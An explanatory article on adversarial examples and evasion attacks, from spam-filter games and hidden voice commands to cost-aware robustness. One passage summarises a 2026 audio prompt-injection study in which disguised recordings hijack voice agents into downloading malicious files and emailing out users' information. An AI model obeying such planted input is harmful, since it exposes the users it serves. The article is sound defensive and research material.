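# Adversarial examples beyond images: machine learning systems whose inputs an attacker chooses

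## What it means for an attacker to choose the inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. Spammers were writing such inputs to get past email filters before the term existed, and attackers can now use them against language models that process web pages and audio recordings. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. Since 2013, much of this research has used photographs, with a rule that no pixel may change by more than a small fixed amount. How well that rule fits real attackers depends on what they want and what they are free to change.

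### A classifier and the data it expects

Many of the systems under attack are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe the usual way to build one in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. A designer chooses a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a learning algorithm sets those numbers using many example inputs and their correct outputs, so nobody writes the sorting rule by hand.

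The formula works on numbers, so the filter first turns the email into a list of numbers, called features. A feature might be 1 if a certain word appears and 0 if it does not. An invented filter with three such features starts every email with a total of −1, then adds 2 for "free", adds 1.5 for "winner" and subtracts 2 for "meeting". A message containing "free" and "winner" has a total of 2.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any total z into a score between 0 and 1. This message scores 0.92, which the filter's owner can read as a 92% chance of spam. If the spammer adds the word "meeting", the total falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.62.

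The owner still has to pick a threshold, the score above which an email goes to the spam folder. Google's course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives an example in which one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 catches both, while 0.95 catches only the first. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives (innocent emails in the spam folder) and more false negatives (spam in the inbox). With a threshold of 0.9, the invented spammer reaches the inbox by adding one word.

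Designers normally test a classifier on data they kept out of training. This assumes that the examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that no example depends on any other and that all of them, in training and in testing, come from the same source. Goodfellow (2018) explained in a security workshop talk, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, that an attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The inputs no longer come from the same source, because the attacker looks for unusual ones. They are also no longer independent, because an attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can send it repeatedly. A filter that misses one spam message in a thousand does very well on test data, but it is close to useless against a spammer who finds such a message and sends it a million times.

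An attacker who chooses the inputs to a trained model is carrying out an evasion attack, whereas one who corrupts the training data is carrying out a poisoning attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks.

### Two definitions

The term "adversarial example" dates from a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who imperceptibly changed images that a neural network had classified correctly so that it got them wrong. Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write that paper, has since argued for a wider sense. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI post by Goodfellow and five co-authors, defines the term more broadly as an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a ...".

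In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow drew three consequences from the idea that an attacker chooses the inputs. First, the attacker need not start from a clean input and alter it slightly. His example was an unaltered phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, a deliberately odd setting, which a leading image tagger labelled only "material". Second, a model's output is judged by whether it is correct, not by whether it matches human perception, since people fall for illusions too. Third, an input can be an adversarial example even if the attack fails. If only successful attacks counted, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare defences.

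The narrow definition is still common. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2017), co-written by Goodfellow and Bengio, limits the term to an input "modified very slightly" to cause a misclassification. Goodfellow also co-wrote the broader definition that year. NIST's glossary defines the term as "a modified testing sample" that induces an error, which excludes failed attempts and inputs written from scratch.

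In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued for the broad definition, under which an input counts as adversarial if an adversary supplied it, whether or not it resembles an innocent one. They worried that a researcher who adopts the narrow definition will build a defence against slight changes, report that the model is more secure, and never test it against a spammer who composes an image from scratch. Some defences against slight changes also cause the model to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which gives an attacker more errors to exploit.

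The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. That wording isn't limited to small changes, so a provider who tests only small changes has probably covered only part of it. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

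### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and their costs, and the order in which the attacker and defender move. Goodfellow treats it as the definition of a game, and a result about one game may not hold for another.

In an untargeted attack, any error will do. A spammer, for example, only needs the filter to output something other than "spam". A targeted attack needs a specific error. Someone trying to get past a face recognition camera into a secure building has to be identified as a person with access, so being mistaken for a random stranger does not help. The attacker's gain does not always equal the defender's loss, because the defender may also care about mistakes that do not help the attacker.

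An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker has its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Between these extremes, an attacker may know the type of model but not its parameters, may or may not be able to send trial inputs, and may see a full score or only the final label. Goodfellow complained that authors use "black-box" loosely. NIST regards white-box attacks as a worst-case test and black-box attacks as the most practical.

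Keeping a model's parameters secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and use them on the real target. This is called a transfer attack. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Goodfellow showed in the lecture, images were built to fool four neural networks, and a fifth network that the attack had not used classified between 0% and 6% of them correctly.

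It matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues note that this works against any attack method that does not depend on the defender's model, because such a method produces inputs of a certain kind. Goodfellow's example is text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites once used to keep out bots. The website is the side trying to fool a machine, and it has to publish its puzzle first. Neural networks trained on such puzzles have beaten them since 2013.

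If the defender commits first, the model has to withstand every method anyone might later invent, while the attacker needs only one that works and can design it around the defence (an adaptive attack). Goodfellow called this version "extremely difficult" and the main reason the problem remained unsolved. White-box studies implicitly assume this order, since the attacker can study a model's parameters only after the model exists. In practice the game often repeats. Spammers and filter operators have been responding to each other for decades, and whichever side moved last has the advantage.

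### Five kinds of permitted action

Gilmer and colleagues classified the attacker's options by whether the attacker must start from a given input and how much of it they must preserve.

The strictest rule lets attackers alter an input they are given only in ways that a person could not detect. The standard example is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after an attacker adds faint, carefully computed noise. In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers needed to obey this rule. Subtlety often helps attackers deny an attack or keep using it for longer, but if a subtle attack fails, they can try a cruder one.

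Under a content-preserving rule, the attacker still starts from a given input but may change it as visibly as he likes, as long as the content survives. For example, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, because the audience is on his side and only wants to see the fight.

A non-suspicious input can be anything that seems genuine to a person who encounters it. An attacker who hides a command to a voice assistant in a voicemail or a television advertisement is limited to inputs of this kind.

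Email spammers work under a content constraint. They choose the words, the layout and the images, and the only requirement is that the payload, an advertisement, reaches the reader. Malware authors face the same kind of constraint, but their payload is code that must still run and do its damage, and human perception may not matter. Dalvi and colleagues had formalized the spam case as a game by 2004, well before the work on photographs.

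Under the last rule, the input is unconstrained. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold up a mask, a photograph or anything else, and nobody is watching. The thief must physically make the object, but Gilmer and colleagues count that as a separate limit, which can accompany any of the five rules.

### Voice assistants

The right category for an attack on a voice assistant depends heavily on the surroundings. Gilmer and colleagues classify it under non-suspicious inputs only if someone is in the room listening and the assistant does not confirm the command aloud. An attacker who does not mind the device announcing "door unlocked" has no reason to avoid a strange noise either, so the input is unconstrained.

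In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) tried to make voice commands that a phone would recognise but people would hear as strange noise. Their black-box method reduced a spoken command to the acoustic features that speech recognisers commonly use, then turned those features back into sound, which removed much of the detail people rely on to understand speech. They restored some detail if the phone no longer recognised the result, and removed more if people still understood it. They played the commands over background noise from a loudspeaker about three metres from two smartphones, and paid online workers to transcribe the same recordings.

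| Garbled command | Phones recognised it | People understood it |
|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 95% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 45% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 40% | 94% |

The phones recognised the garbled "OK Google" slightly more often than the clear version, which they recognised 90% of the time. "Call 911" failed as a hidden command because people understood the garbled version far better than the phones did. The workers could replay each clip and earned a bonus for correct answers, so a phone's owner, hearing the sound once, would probably do worse. The phones stopped recognising the garbled commands beyond 3.5 metres.

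By 2018, a hidden voice command no longer had to sound strange. The Next Web (2018) reported that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had hidden "OK Google, browse to evil.com" in an ordinary sentence and in a clip of Verdi's *Requiem*, and that Mozilla's transcription software had transcribed the command. Carlini said at the time that nobody had yet reported such an attack in use. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that near-perfect concealment was the right thing to measure. Whether a barely altered recording is less suspicious than a short burst of noise depends on where it is played.

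In the most developed version so far, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that take in both speech and text and, in some products, can search the web or send email. Their attacker is a third party who controls only a recording, such as a meeting that the user asks the assistant to transcribe, and who can neither see nor change the user's request. This attacker has a clearer reason for stealth than in earlier versions, because the user is present and may listen to the recording. The attacker also has the model's parameters, which Chen and colleagues consider realistic because many companies publish their models or closely related ones.

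Researchers disguised their changes to audio recordings as natural reverberation and trained the attack on many user requests so that it would work on new ones. Average success rates on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96% across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour. Recordings prepared on the researchers' own machines also made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure run searches, download malicious files and email out the user's information.

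This is close to the indistinguishable change that Gilmer and colleagues had found no use for in 2018. The match is imperfect because the user may not have a clean copy of the recording to compare, so the attacker only has to produce something that sounds like a meeting in an echoing room. An echo can alter nearly every instant of a recording, some of them a lot, so a limit on the change at each instant would be a poor description of what this attacker may do.

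### Gradients and distances

Attackers with white-box access usually find their inputs by following a gradient. A gradient lists, for each number in the input, how fast the model's output would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. In the invented spam filter, the gradient of the total is 2 for "free", 1.5 for "winner" and −2 for "meeting", so a spammer can see which word to add. The gradient for an image has thousands of entries, but the procedure is the same. OpenAI's post describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, works out which direction of change makes "cat" more probable, and pushes the pixels a little way in that direction.

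A defender can keep an attacker from following the gradient, for instance by releasing only the label "airplane" and not "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". But the model still misclassifies the same images as before, and the attacker can often find them with a transfer attack from a substitute model.

To limit how far the attacker pushes, researchers need a measure of distance between the original input and the altered one. Three are common:

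- L0 counts how many numbers changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add the squares, take the square root.
- L-infinity is the size of the largest single change.

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4), and an attacker turns it into (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The changes are (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0). Two pixels changed, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4. If the attacker instead brightened all four pixels by 0.1, the L0 distance would be 4, the L2 distance 0.2, and the L-infinity distance 0.1. An L-infinity limit of ε = 0.3 therefore forbids the first change but allows the second.

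Goodfellow preferred L-infinity because limiting it helps keep an image's original label correct, which has little to do with whether people notice the change. To score a model on an altered image, a researcher has to know the right answer, and asking people to label every image is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to turn a 4 into another digit, the researcher can reuse the original label. On images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each, Goodfellow compared random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel with the gap between different digits. By L2, the noisy 4 was 4.8 away from the original, while one particular 4 was only 2.83 away from a 9, although anyone can still read the noisy digit. By L-infinity, the noise measured 0.3, less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits. A cap on each pixel stops the attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels and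 so erasing a pen stroke or drawing a new one.

Goodfellow thought the L-infinity limit was relevant mainly to visual object recognition, and even there he regarded it as a tool for basic research and not a model of real attacks. For malware detection, the lecture notes suggest studying changes that leave the program working.

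## A spam filter that expects the spammer: Dalvi and colleagues, 2004

An L-infinity limit does not suit spammers either. A filter's word features are either 0 or 1, so a limit below 1 forbids every change, and a limit of 1 lets the spammer rewrite the whole message. Nine years before the 2013 paper on photographs, Dalvi, Domingos and three colleagues at the University of Washington treated spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). In this game, the spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains something if the message reaches the inbox. They worked out the spammer's best move against an ordinary filter, and then the filter's best reply.

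Simple statistical spam filters worked well until spammers began inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found new ones. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of this repair work, though they thought complete automation was impossible. Learning methods for data that drift over time already existed, but they did not account for drift that depended on the filter itself.

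### Naive Bayes as a sum of log-odds

The filter in this game is a naive Bayes classifier, the standard choice for spam at the time. It learns by counting how often each word appears in spam and in innocent email. Suppose "meeting" appears in 1% of the training spam and 10% of the innocent email. Finding "meeting" in a new email is then ten-to-one evidence against spam. The classifier multiplies the ratios for all its words, together with the overall ratio of spam to innocent email. It is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of each other within each class, although words like "mortgage" and "refinance" tend to appear together.

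Logarithms turn the product into a sum, called the log-odds:

log [P(spam | x) / P(innocent | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(innocent)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | innocent)]

Here x is the email and xᵢ is its i-th feature. A sum of zero means the email is equally likely to be spam or innocent, and a higher sum means spam is more likely. If "meeting" is present, it contributes ln(0.01/0.10), or −2.3. If it is absent, it contributes ln(0.99/0.90), or about +0.1. A spammer who adds the word therefore lowers the sum by 2.4.

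The owner's threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Dalvi and colleagues gave the owner 1 point for every email classified correctly and −1 for every spam message let through. An innocent email in the spam folder cost 10 points in one set of experiments, 100 in another and 1,000 in a third. If p is the probability that an email is spam, then with a penalty of 10 it pays to block the email when

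p − 10(1 − p) > −p + (1 − p)

which simplifies to p/(1 − p) > 5.5. The filter should block an email only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as innocent, a probability of about 85%. With a penalty of 100 the ratio has to exceed 50.5 (98%), and with a penalty of 1,000 it has to exceed 500.5 (99.8%).

The right penalty for blocking an innocent email depends on what the filter does with blocked email. In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues treated blocking an innocent email as 999 times as bad as missing a spam message if the filter deletes blocked email, and 9 times as bad if it returns the email and asks the sender to use a private address. They concluded that naive Bayes was not safe enough for a filter that deletes email, because with a penalty of 999, one blocked innocent message could make the filter worse than having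 none.

### The cheapest disguise

In the general form of the game, both sides have benefits and costs. The filter's owner gets the points above, minus the cost of measuring whichever features the filter uses. That cost is negligible for email, although Dalvi and colleagues note that in counter-terrorism it can mean large staffs and expensive equipment. The spammer gets a payoff for each spam message, minus the cost of the changes:

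spammer's utility = average of [U(answer, truth) − W(x, A(x))]

A(x) is the message that the spammer sends in place of x, and W is the total cost of the changes. In the experiments, the spammer earned 20 for each spam message that got through and nothing for one that was blocked. The spammer cannot alter other people's legitimate email and earns nothing from it.

A spammer will not change an advertisement so much that it stops selling the product. The model can represent this limit by assigning such changes a cost greater than the spammer's gain. Costs can also differ between adding and removing words, so adding a word can have a low cost even when removing the product's name has a prohibitive one.

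Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer knows the filter's parameters and can therefore compute the gap, which is the email's log-odds of being spam minus the logarithm of the threshold. The filter blocks the email if the gap is positive. In that case, the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that reduces the log-odds by at least the gap, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from getting through. Otherwise, the spammer sends the email unchanged.

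Suppose a spam message has a gap of 3.0, and the spammer can add four words, at a cost of 1 each, that lower the log-odds by 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. The best three lower the log-odds by only 2.8, so the spammer needs all four, which lower them by 3.3. The disguise costs 4 and the gain is 20, leaving a profit of 16.

When every word costs the same, the spammer can simply add the best words first. Unequal prices make the problem harder. Suppose the gap is 1.5 and the spammer pays by the character:

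| Word | Lowers the log-odds by | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 12 |
| B | 0.9 | 5 |
| C | 0.7 | 8 |
| D | 0.5 | 4 |

Choosing the most effective words first gives A and B, which total 17 characters. Choosing the words with the most effect per character first gives B, D and then A, which total 21. The shortest answer is B and C, at 13 characters, and neither method finds it.

This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. Here the items packed are the words the spammer leaves out. All four words together lower the log-odds by 3.3, so the spammer can leave out words worth at most 1.8 in total, and wants those words to be as long as possible. Leaving out A and D, worth 1.7 together, saves 16 of the 29 characters. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case exactly without the work growing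 explosively as the problem gets larger.

Dalvi and colleagues got round this by rounding the log-odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, a technique that solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers. In units of 0.1, the gap in the example is 15. The program first finds the fewest characters needed to gain each amount from 1 to 15 using only word A, then using A and B, and so on. With A and B, a gain of 15 takes 17 characters. When C becomes available, the program compares that total with the best one that includes C. Adding C takes 8 characters and leaves 8 units to gain. The program looks up the shortest way to gain those with A and B, which is B alone at 5 characters, so the new total is 13. Word D brings no improvement.

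The running time grows with the gap in units times the number of possible feature values, so finer rounding takes longer, though it gives a more exact answer. The program can also skip messages that aren't worth disguising. If the gap is 30 and the gain is 20, the spammer needs to lower the log-odds by at least 1.5 per unit of cost. If the best available change lowers them by only 1.2 per unit, the program doesn't need to search.

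### The filter's reply

Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if each change the spammer might make from one message to another is either impossible or carries a penalty of 1. Finding it would require knowing the probability of every possible message. The general game also has far too many strategies to search. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different emails and 2^1024 ways of labelling them. Dalvi and colleagues left equilibria for later research and assumed a sequence of moves closer to practice, in which someone deploys an ordinary filter, the spammer adapts to it, and the filter's owner adapts to the spammer.

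For the last of these moves, the owner needs to know how often spammers send a given message, which differs from how often they would have written it if there were no filter. Call the email that arrives x′. Its probability under spam is now the total probability of all the messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

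The sum includes x′ itself only if the spammer would have left it unchanged, either because it already passes the plain filter or because disguising it would take more effort than it is worth. The probabilities for innocent email stay the same.

Suppose an email has an innocent weight (the share of innocent email overall, times the probability of this message among innocent email) of 0.0008. Its spam weight, before counting disguised spam, is 0.0001. The plain filter lets it through because the ratio of spam weight to innocent weight is 0.125, below the threshold of 5.5. Now suppose the messages a spammer would have disguised as this one have a combined weight of 0.006. The aware filter, which takes the spammer's move into account, adds this to the spam weight, for a total of 0.0061. The ratio is then 7.6, so the aware filter blocks the email. If the penalty for a false positive is 100 instead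 of 10, the threshold is 50.5 and the aware filter also lets the email through.

The paper's pseudocode for this step seems to contain a misprint. When it computes the value of answering "spam", it multiplies the innocent weight by the utility of missing a spam message, but it should use the utility of blocking an innocent email. With the formula as printed, the penalty for false positives would not affect the decision.

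Checking every possible original message would take too long, so Dalvi and colleagues narrowed the search by assuming that the spammer makes no unnecessary changes. Undoing any one change must therefore make the plain filter block the message again. If an email scores 0.3 below the blocking threshold, the spammer may have added a word that lowers the score by 0.5, because removing it would put the email back above the threshold. A word that lowers the score by only 0.2 can be ruled out, because the email would have passed without it.

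They also proved that if the easiest way to disguise a message is to add four words, then the same message with three of them already in it needs only the fourth. The program can therefore find part of the sum quickly by looking at messages that differ from x′ in a single feature. The resulting figure is too low if the spammer made several changes, but Dalvi and colleagues found that the method worked well in their experiments.

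### Results on two email collections

Researchers cannot easily publish somebody's inbox, so Androutsopoulos and colleagues built a substitute called Ling-Spam. It combines 481 spam messages that Androutsopoulos received with 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list about linguistics. Dalvi and colleagues used this collection and a second one, Email-Data, which has 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate ones about conferences and jobs. They split each collection into ten parts and tested on each part in turn.

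The spammer had three sets of options. Under "add words", the spammer could only insert words, at a cost of 1 each, so a gain of 20 allowed about 20 words. Under "add length", each added character cost 0.1, so the same gain allowed about 200 characters. Under "synonym", the spammer could only replace words with synonyms listed in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, again at a cost of 1 each. These replacements were meant to keep the sales message while removing words such as "free" and "sale".

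The table shows how many of the 481 spam emails in Ling-Spam were missed and how many of the 2,412 innocent emails were blocked. "Penalty" is how much blocking an innocent email counts against a filter.

| Filter and email | Penalty 10: missed / blocked | Penalty 100: missed / blocked | Penalty 1,000: missed / blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Plain, add words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
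| Aware, add words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Plain, add length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Aware, add length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Plain, synonym | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Aware, synonym | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

At a penalty of 10, adding words got every spam message past the plain filter. The aware filter missed 93, one fewer than the plain filter had missed before the attack, so the added words gained the spammer nothing. Substituting synonyms worked less well against the plain filter, which still caught 73 messages, probably because many words have few synonyms or none. But the aware filter also countered this attack less effectively, missing 164 messages.

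Dalvi and colleagues mainly reported average utility per email, which makes the aware filter look even better. With a penalty of 1,000, the counts in the table give the plain filter an average of 0.54 before any attack and the aware filter 0.89 under the add-words attack. Almost all of the difference comes from a single innocent email that the plain filter blocked. The counts of missed spam are better evidence of what the method achieved.

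On Email-Data, where more than half of the messages are spam, the attacks pushed the plain filter's average utility below zero, while the aware filter still identified a large share of the spam. Both filters did only slightly worse on Email-Data when Dalvi and colleagues trained them on Ling-Spam. The computation was also fast for the time. The aware filter took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average, and the spammer's calculation took about as long, except under "add length", where it took about half a second.

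### Why the false positives disappeared

The aware filter blocked fewer innocent emails than the plain one, even though it was built to be more suspicious. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered. If an email looks like obvious spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, it probably did not come from a spammer.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, found the same effect in a different collection of email and explained it in the same way. The effect depends entirely on the spammer behaving as predicted. The formula assigns a spam probability of zero to an undisguised message if the plain filter would block it and the spammer would find it worth disguising. The aware filter therefore lets the message through, so a spammer who doesn't know about the filter and sends the original advertisement unchanged would reach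 the inbox.

Dalvi and colleagues report the aware filter's performance only on email that their model spammer had processed, so the published results do not show this weakness. They list suboptimal spammers and multiple attackers as future work. An owner could run both filters and block whatever either flags, but that would bring back the plain filter's false positives.

### Repeated rounds

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game over repeated rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words. At the end of each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the filter's latest decisions and used it to plan the next disguise. This was a simplification because the real filter was no longer naive Bayes, but the model performed almost as well as the filter. The filter's owner used the same model to plan the next response.

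The aware filter did much better than the plain one in every round, but its average utility kept alternating between two values. To see why, suppose that "syntax" is one of the most innocent words in the first round. Spammers add it to their messages, the aware filter labels those messages as spam, and in the next model "syntax" no longer looks innocent. Spammers then switch to other words, such as "conference". The model after that learns from email in which spam no longer contains "syntax", so the word looks innocent again and spammers go back to it.

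The cycle depends on each model learning only from the latest round. A filter trained on all earlier rounds would probably keep associating "syntax" with spam for longer. Dalvi and colleagues left open how far the repeated game could be solved analytically and whether it would converge.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The aware filter's results depend on the spammer believing the filter is still naive. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that Dalvi and colleagues modeled only the first two steps of the game, so the spammer never chooses its best response to the improved filter.

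The earlier example shows how little extra effort a spammer could need to evade the aware filter. The spammer needed to close a gap of 3.0 and added four words worth 3.3, which left the message 0.3 below the threshold. Suppose the spammer adds three more words worth 0.4 each. The message is now 1.5 below the threshold, and removing any single added word, even the one worth 1.2, would not bring it back above. If the original message contained no innocent word worth more than 1.5, the aware filter finds no message that a cost-minimizing spammer would have disguised as this one, so it lets the spam through, as the plain filter does. The attack now costs 7 instead of 4, and the gain is still 20.

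So the method can fail against a spammer who puts in either less or more effort than predicted. It works best when the owner knows the spammer's goal and roughly how much it is worth to the spammer, and when the spammer has not yet noticed the new filter. The results measure the owner's advantage from moving last.

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed complete information. Each side knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer knows every parameter of the filter. They admitted this was unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess. Attackers who lack this knowledge may be able to learn what they need by sending trial messages.

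The filter's owner is also unlikely to know the spammer's exact costs and beliefs. Naveiro and colleagues called the assumption that both sides share this knowledge unrealistic in security, and replaced the fixed values with probability distributions. Their filter simulates many possible spammers, works out what each would do, and uses the results to weight the possible original messages. They tested it on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add at most one word.

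When the simulated spammer behaved almost exactly as the owner assumed, the fixed-value filter did as well as the new one, and allowing for a lot of uncertainty only reduced accuracy. As the spammer's estimate of the risk of being blocked moved away from the assumed value, the fixed-value filter became less accurate than the new one, which stayed above 87% accuracy throughout. This is encouraging, but the simulated spammer could add only one word, which made it far weaker than one who can add 20. The number of original messages to consider also grows rapidly with each extra word, and Naveiro and colleagues needed approximations to keep the computation manageable.

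Both methods need training data in which the spam has not yet been disguised, because their calculations start from probabilities estimated on that data. Dalvi and colleagues' account of spammers' tricks implies that spam collected from a real inbox has often been disguised already. A filter trained on it would treat disguised messages as originals and calculate how a spammer would disguise them a second time.

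### What it costs to change a word

The researchers chose the price of 1 per word and the gain of 20 themselves. The programmer Graham had already argued informally about the effort of changing words in *So Far, So Good*, an early essay on Bayesian filters. Of the tricks he considered, he thought only rewriting spam in less suspicious language was likely to work, but that it took a lot of effort. A mortgage advertisement is hard to write without the word "mortgage", which his filter gave a spam probability of 0.9995, or log-odds of about 7.6. That is more than twice the gap in the first example. Each spammer would also need different euphemisms from those that earlier mortgage spammers had used.

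Software soon made it easier to substitute synonyms. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, built a program that looked up suspicious words in WordNet, tried to identify the intended meaning, and substituted a less suspicious word. In their most aggressive test, it also disguised some words by swapping letters for similar characters, such as "@" for "a". They tested three real filters on 100 spam messages from May 2007, with all headers except the subject line removed. The number that got through rose from 25 to 56 for DSPAM, from 25 to 32 for SpamAssassin and from 15 to 23 for Gmail.

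DSPAM relied heavily on word statistics. SpamAssassin used them too, and under the attack the share of messages with the highest possible spam score from word statistics fell from 30% to 2%. But SpamAssassin also checked links against lists of known spam sites, and one bad link could be enough to block a message whatever its wording. The link is often part of the payload, because it takes the reader to whatever the spammer is selling. Replacing it means setting up a new address, which is harder than replacing a word.

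Language models have reduced the cost of rewording much further. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make spam less aggressive and replace suspicious wording while keeping all the links. Rewording an email cost about 0.17 cents, and a spammer can send each version to thousands of people. Of 137 reworded emails with most of their headers removed, 101 (73.7%) got past SpamAssassin. A simpler program that replaced suspicious words one by one from a fixed dictionary got no emails past the filter in that condition.

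The 73.7% figure overstates what a spammer would gain. With headers left on, only 9.4% of the reworded emails got through. The emails stripped of headers were also unusual, because SpamAssassin had let 91% of stripped spam through before any rewording, and Josten and Weis tested only messages it had caught. The messages were almost 20 years old. The model also refused about a fifth to a quarter of the requests, and a newer model, GPT-4o, refused nearly 95%.

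The 2004 cost formula does not fit rewording by a language model well. Dalvi and colleagues added up a separate cost for each changed feature, so changing 50 words cost 50 times as much as changing one. A language model can change most of the words in an email, or generate a paragraph of text, for a single small fee. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) tests generated paragraphs, among other attacks, on six deep-learning filters.

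### Costs after the turn to pixels

After the 2013 work on images, researchers largely stopped describing attacks by their cost and used mathematical distances instead, according to Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They argued for going back to costs when the data are records with different kinds of entries, as in fraud detection. A fraudster might change a payment from $200 to $2,000 and the device from an Android phone to an iPhone. Each change has a price, but it makes little sense to ask whether either is imperceptible.

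They also let the attacker's gain vary, whereas Dalvi and colleagues valued every delivered spam message at 20. A fraudulent payment of $2,000 is worth more to the thief than one of $200, so the thief can afford to spend more on disguising it. In their tests on payment records, attacks on one undefended fraud detector made an average profit of $125 each, and the attacker could turn nearly every test example into a successful attack.

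The simplest defence is to ignore every feature that the attacker can change. This reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3% at detecting Twitter bots, but from 68.0% to 55.6% on a set of loan applications, where guessing would give about 50%. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacks generated against it. Training against an attacker with a fixed budget worked if the real attacker had that budget or less. But on the loan data, some of these models let a profit-seeking attacker earn more than before, because the training had given large and small gains equal importance. Training against an attacker who weighs cost against gain worked better against profit-seekers, and about as well against attackers with a fixed budget.

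The owner still has to estimate what an attack costs. Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound is enough, since a defence that holds against cheap attacks also holds against more expensive ones. But that bound can go out of date. Graham estimated that rewriting spam took a lot of work, which was reasonable when a person had to do it but far too high once a language model could do it for a fraction of a cent.

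## Learning a spam filter's weak points by querying it

In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming of the POPFile spam filter project told the MIT Spam Conference how a spammer who knows none of a filter's parameters could still find words that defeat it. Dalvi and colleagues, who published their game the same year, assumed that the spammer knows all the parameters.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on the spam filter POPFile from an earlier talk. The first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second used feedback from a web bug in each message, a remote image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the email, so Graham-Cumming could see which messages had got through. Whenever one did, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the words he had added to it. After sending 10,000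 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through.

He considered this impractical, and an email program that does not load remote images cuts off the feedback. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, agreed that the effort was too great for one inbox but thought it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter.

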